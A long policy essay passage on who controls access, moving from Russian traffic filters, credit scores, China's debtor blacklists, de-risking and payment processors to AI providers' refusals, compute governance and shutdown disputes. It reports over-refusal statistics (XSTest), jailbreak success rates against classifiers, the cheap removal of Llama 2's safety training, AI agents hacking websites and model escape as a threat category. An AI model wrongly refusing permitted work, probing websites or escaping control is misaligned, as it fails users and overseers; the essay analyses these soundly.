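Other problems depend more on Russia's lack of independent courts. In a country with independent courts, a bank could ask a judge whether the security service may require it to install interception equipment before it can reach its customers, and an excluded company could demand reasons. Russian courts have mostly pushed operators to comply with the state's controls. In March 2026 Mediazona found that magistrates in Moscow and St Petersburg were fining internet providers whose traffic had bypassed the state's filters, and had convicted the provider in every case with a recorded verdict. An operator can therefore expect a fine if traffic bypasses the filters, but the February law protects it when it cuts customers off on the FSB's orders.

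Independent courts could make the selection fairer but could not lengthen the list much. If a judge ordered the ministry to add an excluded bank when the equipment was already at its limit, the ministry would have to remove another service.

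## How do credit and payment systems decide who may trade?

Internet access is of little use for shopping without a way to pay, and banks, lenders and card companies decide who gets one. They have good reasons to refuse some people, because unpaid loans cost them money and criminals also use bank accounts. But a refusal can keep someone from renting a flat or running a business.

### From data to refusal

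A credit score predicts how likely a person is to repay. Germany's best-known score comes from SCHUFA, a private company that collects data from over 10,000 businesses, including banks, phone companies and utilities. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, people in Germany need an up-to-date credit report to rent a home, open a bank account or buy a car on credit.

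To build a score, the company checks which facts about past borrowers were linked to missed payments. For example, someone who has just opened several accounts may be a higher risk than someone who has held one for 20 years. A statistical model gives each fact a weight, and the company applies those weights to each new applicant. The lender then chooses a cut-off and refuses applicants whose scores fall below it.

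Suppose 1,000 people each apply for a €1,000 loan. The lender earns €100 if a borrower repays and loses €600 if a borrower defaults. The score sorts the applicants into five bands of 200, with default rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Bands the lender accepts | Loans | Defaults | Refused, but would have repaid | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two | 400 | 14 | 460 | €30,200 |
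| Best three | 600 | 34 | 280 | €36,200 |
| Best four | 800 | 74 | 120 | €28,200 |
| All five | 1,000 | 154 | 0 | −€7,800 |

The lender earns most by accepting the best three bands. It then refuses 400 people, 280 of whom would have repaid, so 70% of its refusals are false positives. Accepting the fourth band would give 160 more people a loan they could repay, but 40 more would default, which can ruin a borrower as well as cost the lender money. The lender has no reason to accept that band, because it counts a mistaken refusal as €100 of lost profit, while the applicant may lose a job that requires a car. Like a driver on Pigou's narrow road, the lender bears only part of the harm its choice causes.

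Lenders also rarely find out when they have refused someone who would have repaid, because their accounts show only what happened to the loans they made. To measure this error, a lender would have to accept some applicants below the cut-off and see whether they repaid. A more accurate score would reduce both defaults and mistaken refusals, but it may require more data about everybody.

### Is a score already a decision?

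A lender refused a loan to a German applicant, identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that lenders make the decisions. This left OQ with nobody to challenge, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

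The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. EU data protection law forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects unless the contract requires them, a law with safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the court had never interpreted this rule before.

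Lenders may still be able to get around the ruling by having an employee look at each application and treat the score as one factor among several. This helps applicants only if the employee sometimes overrules the score.

In February 2025 the same court decided an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

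The German cabinet approved a bill responding to the SCHUFA ruling in February 2024, as SCHUFA's own entry in the Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten* (2026) records. Parliament had not passed the bill when the legislative term ended in 2025.

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in March 2026. It uses 12 criteria instead of 250 and runs from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA says that consumers and companies now see the same number for the first time. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has published the criteria and their relative influence, so people can in principle check their own score. Comparing credit card offers also no longer lowers a person's score.

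A score that people can check may still seem unfair to them. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen from "very good" or better to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. They could see which criteria had lowered the score, but not whether those criteria deserved so much weight. Many Germans still depend on the older scores. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, about 25% of client companies have switched, and SCHUFA expects about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026.

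### China has many lists and no national score

In China, "social credit" is a loose name for several separate systems, including a court list of debtors, regulators' ratings of companies and some cities' points schemes. The government does not give every citizen a single score that rises with good behaviour and falls with bad, though many people outside China believe it does. Sesame Credit, a score inside the private payment app Alipay, probably added to the confusion.

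The city schemes come closest to the popular belief. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, according to a 2018 report in Foreign Policy. A traffic ticket cost five points, and people with high scores got a discount on heating. But the points counted only within that local scheme. After some local governments went too far, the central government told them in December 2020 that penalties needed a legal basis. It now publishes a national list of permitted penalties, most recently in 2025.

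China is building something like the feared national score, but for businesses. Zhou reports in *China Customs Compliance Alert* that the customs authority has rated importers and exporters on a five-tier system since 1 April 2026. A few days earlier, the government released its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which calls for a more unified system. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports that the plan provides for common rules on public ratings and is meant to help small firms obtain finance.

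### Debtors who may not fly

The court list has restricted far more people than the city schemes. Since October 2013, Chinese courts have listed people and companies that fail to carry out a judgment, most often by not paying a debt. China Services Info's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* explains that the courts publish the list online, with names and identification details. People on the list may not buy plane or high-speed train tickets or serve as company executives. Airlines and railways enforce the travel ban by checking identity card and passport numbers. Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019) reports that by July 2019 the courts had listed over 14.5 million people and blocked about 27.3 million plane ticket purchases and nearly 6 million train ticket purchases.

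The list has recently begun to shrink. The Chinese financial news service 智通財經 (2025) reported that courts added 2.457 million entries in 2024, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million. In the first half of 2025 they added 1.033 million and about 1.1 million came off, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). China Daily quotes a court official as saying that the total fell again over the whole of 2025.

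Officials defend the list by arguing that a judgment is worth little if the loser can ignore it. Courts received 5.3 million new enforcement cases in the first half of 2025, and the creditors include ordinary people, such as unpaid workers. A travel ban is also milder than prison. Cao (2026) reports in *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* that courts held only 4,461 people criminally liable for defying rulings in 2025.

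Many listed debtors do pay. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) counted 2.46 million people who had complied, out of 10.59 million people and companies listed by then. That is just under a quarter, and some of the rest had no money to pay. The figure doesn't show how many paid because of the ban, since some would have paid anyway.

Critics object most strongly to the treatment of debtors who have no money. The list is meant for people who can pay and refuse to. Those who lack the assets go on a separate "restricted consumption" list. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025) says this list bars them from luxuries such as first-class travel and high-end hotels, but the Supreme People's Court's 2015 rules also bar them from flights, the fastest trains and paying for expensive private schools for their children. China has no nationwide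 personal bankruptcy law that would let an honest debtor start again. Shenzhen has run a pilot since 2021 but had settled only 350 cases by the end of 2024.

The Supreme People's Court has told lower courts to distinguish carefully between dishonest debtors and those who can't pay, and GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* describes model cases the court has published. The distinction reduces the stigma for debtors who can't pay but does not necessarily let them board a plane. A travel ban can't make people pay money they don't have, and it may keep them from travelling to work that would let them earn it.

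The list is also only as fair as the court judgments behind it. Liu Hu, a Chinese journalist who had written about official corruption, found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case. Listing requires a court finding about the individual, as an interlock for a convicted driver does, but this requirement protects people like Liu only if the court is independent.

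### Getting off a list

China has recently made it easier to remove bad credit records. In March 2025, the Communist Party and government leadership called for a unified credit repair system in the *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025). In November, the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, issued detailed rules that took effect on 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains that the rules let companies apply to have negative records removed from public credit databases.

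China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, offered individuals a separate, one-off amnesty. It said it would stop displaying an overdue amount of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) dating from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid it in full by 31 March 2026. The amnesty applied only to the bank's own credit records and did not take anyone off the court list, so a debtor may have to clear their record in several places.

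China still has no general law on social credit. The government published a draft in November 2022, and CMS has seen no further news of it. Until such a law passes, officials can change much of the system by issuing new documents, as they did with the repair rules.

### Why banks drop whole groups of customers

Banks also exclude people who owe nothing. Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones. Banks that fail to do so can face large penalties. In October 2024, the Canadian-owned TD Bank pleaded guilty to such failures in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

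Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers who send money to a country with a serious laundering problem, and earns $200 a year from each, or $2 million in all. If closing their accounts reduces the yearly risk of a $3 billion penalty by just one in 1,000, the bank saves $3 million a year on average. It gains by dropping all 10,000, even if only a handful are criminals. It could check each customer thoroughly instead, but if that costs $300 a head, the checks would use up more than the accounts earn. (All these figures except the penalty are invented.)

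This practice, known as de-risking, particularly affects charities and money-transfer firms that work abroad. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American non-profits working internationally reported banking problems, such as delayed transfers. When a transfer to a disaster area is late, the people who suffer are not the bank's customers, so the bank doesn't take their loss into account.

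Customers often can't find out why a bank closed their account. The law generally forbids banks to reveal that they have reported someone for suspected money laundering, because a warning could help a launderer hide the money. Staff therefore say as little as possible, and innocent customers can't answer the suspicion. Closing the account can also make laundering harder to detect, because the customer may turn to a less careful firm or to cash.

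British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, compared with about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. The figures don't show how many of the account holders had done anything wrong. After the bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account, the FCA asked banks and payment firms why they closed accounts. In September 2023 it reported that no firm had said it closed an account in the previous year mainly because of a customer's political views. But the FCA relied on what the firms told it, and Coutts' internal papers on Farage had discussed his views at length.

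For contracts made from late April 2026, new British rules generally require banks to give customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account. The rules make exceptions for suspected crime, so customers whom a bank wrongly suspects of money laundering may still get no warning or explanation.

### The American order on "debanking"

In the United States, the argument has been mostly about politics. President Trump's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 7 August 2025, targets "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning the refusal of services because of a customer's beliefs or lawful business. According to the Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*, regulators' main duties are to look for banks that have had such policies, take action that may include fines, and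 refer cases of religious discrimination to the attorney general.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted first. Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025) reports that from September 2025 the OCC could count debanking against a bank that wanted to open a branch or merge. In December 2025, the OCC announced preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including oil and gas companies and gun makers. The findings support the complaint that banks had policies restricting these industries, but they don't show how many customers lost accounts or whether fewer have lost them since the executive order.

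The order does little about de-risking, because the penalty for missing a money launderer is as large as before. It could help indirectly, since the OCC (2025) says that banks should make "individualized, objective, and risk-based" decisions, and dropping 10,000 customers at once is not an individualized decision. But a bank that keeps a risky customer to satisfy one regulator could still be fined if that customer launders money.

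The protection is also insecure, because a later president can revoke an executive order. Covington's *Executive order raises temperature on debanking issues* (2025) reports that the OCC issued a fair-access rule in the last weeks of Trump's first term and that the Biden administration soon put it on hold. The order also gives the government more say over whom banks serve, which helps excluded customers only while officials apply it to people they dislike as well as to their supporters.

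### Card companies and video games

Online shops depend on payment companies. In July 2025, Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online store for PC games, removed many adult games. Valve said that losing payment methods would have kept customers from buying its other games, according to 404 Media's *Steam bends to payment processors on porn games*. Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors* (2025) reports that the smaller store itch.io also removed adult games from its listings after a campaign by Collective Shout, an Australian anti-pornography group.

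Mastercard denied evaluating any game or demanding restrictions, and said its network allows all lawful purchases. Valve told Kotaku (2025) that Mastercard had not contacted it directly. But the companies that process Steam's payments had rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule. The rule forbids the sale of offensive material without serious artistic value, along with anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable.

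Both accounts can be true. Mastercard writes a broad rule and can fine those who break it, so the processors interpret it cautiously, and the store removes whatever the processors might object to. Banks drop risky customers for the same reason. The developer of a lawful game loses sales and has nobody to appeal to, because no one has to admit to making the decision.

Payment pressure can also stop real harm. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticizes the payment companies but acknowledges that people had made sexual images of real people without consent, using some of the AI image models that the companies pushed off the site Civitai. Some of the removed games depicted rape or incest, and many people would not want to help sell them. A ban on images that harm identifiable people would cover the nonconsensual images. A rule against anything "unacceptable"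 is much harder to justify when a store can't survive without the company that wrote the rule.

Governments can use the same chokepoint. The United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, and one of them, Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde in 2025 that he had lost the use of American payment cards and online services in Europe. On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the EU to act before a temporary US licence expires by activating a law that shields European companies from foreign sanctions. Amnesty International, in *EU* (2026), asks the EU to give the court access to the European Central Bank and other public banking services.

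### Money that carries conditions

A public digital currency could reduce Europe's dependence on American card companies, but it would also create a new controller of payments. Central banks already issue banknotes, which people can spend without asking anyone. A digital version could be programmable money, which carries conditions on how the holder may spend it. A central bank could technically make the money expire, restrict it to one region, limit how much each person holds or block payments to a type of shop. Blocking a particular product would be harder, because a payment normally includes the seller and the amount but not what the customer bought.

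In October 2020, the Chinese city of Shenzhen tested money that expires. It gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each in e-CNY, the central bank's digital currency, and they had about a week to spend it at participating shops. This was harmless as a gift, much like a voucher, but a wage that expired would take away the worker's freedom to save.

Conditions on payments can also protect people. A customer who pays a gym for a year in advance loses the money if the gym closes. With a smart contract, a program that pays automatically when a condition is met, each month's fee can stay in the customer's wallet until that month begins. The customer agrees to this condition and benefits from it, whereas an expiry date on a wage would serve someone other than the worker.

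The People's Bank of China said in a 2021 white paper that smart contracts must not impair the e-CNY's function as money. That rule seems to prohibit wages that expire, but the bank decides what counts as impairment. Value The Markets' *PBOC Launches Action Plan for Strengthened Digital Yuan Governance* reports that the latest plan for the currency strengthens its smart-contract platform.

That plan also changed the e-CNY from a substitute for cash to something like a bank deposit, according to Caixin's *China to Allow Interest on Digital Yuan in Major Overhaul* (2025). Yicai's *China’s Banks to Start Paying Interest on Digital Yuan From 2026* (2025) adds that banks pay the interest on wallets registered in the owner's real name. People can open a small wallet with only a phone number, but they now have a financial reason to identify themselves.

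The digital euro does not exist yet, and the EU has not adopted a law for it. The European Parliament (2026) wants the law to state that the digital euro "shall not be programmable money". Its text still allows conditional payments. For example, a buyer could reserve money for a seller until a parcel arrives. Unlike the limits on programmable money, this condition applies only to one payment the user has chosen to make, and the seller can then spend the money on anything.

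The text would also bar the ECB from ever accessing data that identifies a person, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Establishment of the digital euro* (2026). Banks and other payment companies would hold that data instead and check every day whether any of their users were under sanctions. They could therefore still refuse or freeze an account without programmable money, as Canadian banks did when they froze ordinary accounts during the 2022 protests.

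The ECB would also limit how many digital euros each person could hold, mainly to keep people from emptying their bank accounts into them during a crisis. It would set the limit below a ceiling chosen by the European Commission. Such a limit restricts everyone equally, whatever they buy, so it is hard to use against a particular person.

Positive Money Europe's *EU Parliament sends digital euro into final negotiations* (2026) reported in July that Parliament had voted 416 to 169 to open negotiations with EU governments on the digital euro. The talks broke up on 19 November without a deal. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026) reports that the unresolved question was whether people under foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognise, such as the ICC judges, should have access. Parliament's text would let the Commission temporarily restore a judge's access,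 but only if a member state asked.

The ECB plans a digital euro pilot with 36 payment companies for the second half of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). It hopes to be ready to issue the currency in 2029 if the law passes in time. Under Parliament's text, people could also pay each other offline by holding two devices close together. The money would move directly between the devices, so no bank could monitor or stop the payment. But users would first have to load the device from a digital euro account, and if a bank froze that account, they could not add more money.

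## Who controls the AI systems that people depend on?

Many people now rely on AI services to write, program or look up medical advice. Most of these services run on the provider's computers, so the provider controls them. Like a bank, it can refuse a request or close an account, but it also shapes what the system tells people.

### From training to a closed account

A provider's control starts with training, when it rewards a model for some kinds of answer and discourages others. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does this. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of broader principles, such as balancing helpfulness against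 avoiding harm. Users can read the constitution, but they can't tell from it how Claude will treat a particular request.

Providers can also screen each request and the model's answer with classifiers like those used on social media posts. Changing a classifier doesn't require retraining the model, so a provider can block a new topic quickly.

Some controls depend on who is using the system. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from ChatGPT users' behaviour whether they are under 18. Adults it mistakes for minors get a restricted service until they prove their age, for example with a selfie.

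Providers also decide when to involve the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers may report conversations that suggest an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025, it had banned the account of a person who went on to commit a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Staff had considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet their threshold. A lower threshold might have led to a warning, but it would also lead OpenAI to report more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

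A provider can also keep a model from the public. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, notes that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible decision, but objects that a private firm made it alone, without public deliberation.

An AI company can change its product for every user overnight. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Users attached to one of them, GPT-4o, protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

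### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Measured error rates depend heavily on what the testers ask. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and OpenAI's GPT-4 about 6%. Both models are now old, and the researchers chose the questions to provoke mistakes, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models wrongly refuse in everyday use.

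In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers meant to block help with weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a hypothetical service with 100 million requests a day would refuse about 380,000 more. Nearly all of those requests would be harmless, since very few people want to build a weapon.

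Most mistaken refusals do little harm, because the user can rephrase the question or try another provider. But a biologist's ordinary questions look more dangerous than a cook's, so the rate for biologists could be much higher than the 0.38% average.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that better filters can't remove all such errors, because whether an answer does harm often depends on context the model lacks. A persuasive email to a company's staff may be ordinary business or an attempt to steal their passwords, so a provider must either refuse some honest customers or help some thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence where the attack arrives, such as in the company's email filter.

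### Bostrom's black ball

The main argument for central control of powerful AI concerns harms on the scale of a pandemic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The technologies drawn so far have been useful, or both useful and harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. No country could have uninvented the bomb, and punishing bombers afterwards would not have saved the cities they destroyed.

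Bostrom concludes that surviving a black ball of this kind would take policing that could stop almost anyone from using it, along with some form of global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. He doesn't recommend building this system and acknowledges that such powers could lead to a global tyranny.

The argument applies to AI only if AI will let a small group kill on a vast scale, perhaps by helping it design a pathogen. This is plausible but unproven. AI companies disclosed several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents hacked or probed websites, but none seems to have caused widespread deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The lack of such deaths is only limited reassurance, because the argument is about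 more capable systems. An attacker would also need materials and a laboratory, which a chatbot can't supply.

It is easier to accept that somebody would want to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s, then killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas.

The argument also requires that central control would work, but even a small failure rate could defeat it. Suppose a billion people had the means to start a pandemic and one in ten million wanted to. There would be 100 attackers, and a system that stopped 99% of them would still miss one, which might be enough. Control would therefore have to be nearly perfect to provide the safety Bostrom describes. Less effective control could still delay the first attack while other people developed vaccines and better detection, which is a more modest reason for it.

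Finally, the control must not do comparable harm itself. Nothing in the urn comparison shows this.

### Controlling the chips

Some proposals would control hardware to avoid monitoring everyone. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. People can copy data and trained models almost for free, but training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that is hard to hide. Very few companies can make those chips.

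A government could keep a register of AI chips or require cloud companies to report their largest customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2023 that an agency license the most powerful models. Sastry and colleagues also examine more drastic mechanisms, such as disabling chips remotely or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

Rules on AI computing power could leave ordinary users alone. Only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. A 2023 US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ calculations for training one model. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting this much compute would cost at least $100 million, and their own inputs imply about $520 million. Either sum is beyond the means of a student or a small firm.

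But the compute threshold misses some dangerous systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than a thousandth of that compute, and a specialised model for designing pathogens might need as little. Once a company has published a trained model, others can alter it cheaply. Researchers used one graphics chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2. As methods improve, each level of ability takes less compute to reach, so a fixed threshold mostly delays access to dangerous abilities.

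Sastry and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe civil liberties, suppress dissent and entrench authoritarian regimes. Hackers might also take over a remote off switch, and companies might capture the regulator. They therefore recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, collecting as little private information as possible, and using these controls only for harms too large to put right afterwards. They also recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year and allowing decisions to be challenged in court.

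Those safeguards are sensible, but exempting consumer hardware will get harder. If ordinary computers can one day train a dangerous model, a regulator must either let that happen or regulate the computers in people's homes. Sastry and colleagues would rather use the large, governable computers to build defences before then. Their plan depends on someone building those defences while the restrictions delay the danger.

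### Could the remedy bring the tyranny?

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that licensing would give a few companies and governments full use of the best models and leave everyone else with only the products those few chose to offer. His objection grows stronger as AI becomes more powerful, because if a model can threaten civilisation, the few people allowed to use it freely will have enormous power over the rest.

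Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has similar fears about central authority over computing. Sastry and colleagues also cite his worry that making people ask permission to compute would slow economic growth.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object on safety grounds to restricting AI to a few organisations. They argue that this creates single points of failure and leaves society with little practice in defending itself if the restriction fails. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work regardless of who has the technology.

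*All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that the loss of freedom in the McCarthy era and under the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed, was in hindsight not worth it, even though the Soviet spies and the terrorists were real. It concludes that no single entity should be in charge of AI, including a well-meaning laboratory or the AI itself.

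Defenders of control can reply that power over AI is already concentrated, because hardly anyone can afford to train the largest models, and that without regulation a few companies would decide for everybody. This is a good argument for rules that bind those companies, but a licence that only they can afford would protect them from competitors. A rule that slowed all the leading companies equally would instead let others catch up.

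Resilience also has limits, because a pathogen could spread in weeks and factories need months to produce a new vaccine. For that kind of harm, it seems reasonable to restrict a narrow set of capabilities in advance. Some of these restrictions need not involve AI, since companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. The critics have a much stronger case on fraud or insults, because victims can be compensated and penalties can work. Bostrom's reasoning supports a few specific barriers, but it doesn't justify giving one body general authority over what people do with AI.

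### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A company's control over its AI models can restrict a government as well as individuals, as a dispute between Anthropic and the US government showed in 2026. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

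The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on 25 September by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that motives don't matter. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't stay on old versions for ever.

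By this logic, almost any provider could count as a risk, since all of them train their models to refuse some things. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

A California court set aside a separate designation in August, and Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court found a violation of free speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's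 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to rehear it.

Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for mass surveillance could protect people who have never used Claude. A government that wants to watch all its citizens has traditionally needed thousands of officials, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If software can do this work, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties still able to refuse.

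But voters can't remove Anthropic's board, and another company could use the same power to hamper a lawful defence operation or to favour a politician it liked. A government that can't predict what its software will refuse has a legitimate complaint. On Pettit's view of freedom as non-domination, it matters a great deal whether anyone can check the company.

Anthropic's two contractual limits were narrow and known in advance, and the department could buy from someone else, so the limits are much easier to defend than a restriction hidden in a model's training. The department's worry about depending on Anthropic was a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The majority nevertheless accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine every use.

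An AI supplier's refusal to let a government use its model for mass surveillance protects people only until a competitor agrees. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever model it bought.

### Who can order a shutdown?

A government can also use a provider's central control for its own ends. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US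 order limiting foreign access*.

Anthropic told AP that the letter did not specify the security concern (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. That would be a serious reason, but according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the department had still not explained its decision when it lifted the controls and access returned around 1 July. The order did not apply to Americans, but it caused them to lose access to the models for more than two weeks.

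Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In October, Politico published the company's own proposal for that process, a confidential draft bill it had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

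Independent evaluators would test the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing. The AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators would need no licence and would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company even if its fee is fixed.

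*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim thinks the draft compares poorly with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give the government more power to halt risky models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite only the part that would override some state AI laws, calling that part "not precise enough".

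After the June order, the draft is partly meant to make a shutdown harder. A judge would have asked the Commerce Department for its evidence, and might have asked why the order had to reach Anthropic's own staff. But the draft puts nearly all the risk of delay on the public. Taking a week to stop a model that is helping someone build a weapon may cause permanent harm, while a week without a new model is usually a nuisance. A brief emergency stop, followed within days by a hearing at which the government had to prove its case, would address both the lack of review and the risk of delay better than the June order or the draft. The draft's narrow list of dangers is easier to defend, since it would keep officials from blocking a model for political answers they disliked.

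### AI run by libraries

Stanger thinks that arguments about who should test or block models don't address the larger problem, which is that the same companies would still train the models, own the computers and write the rules. Letting a company create its own overseer doesn't solve this either. Facebook set up an independent Oversight Board in 2020, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg changed the platform's speech rules without consulting it.

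Stanger's alternative is a federation of AI services run by libraries, unions, tribal nations and other local institutions. A county historical society, for example, could run an AI that is trained on the society's records and cites the box and folder behind each answer. The AI's charter would expire after three years unless the society's board renewed it. People would have to prove their identity to use the most dangerous capabilities, but everyone could use the rest. Operators could prove what software they were running without reading users' conversations.

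Users could also move their history from one provider to another, as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. Stanger regards this as the promise that makes the others enforceable, and the reasoning is good, because closing an account does much less damage if its owner can take years of saved work elsewhere. A legislature could require existing companies to allow such transfers without a federation.

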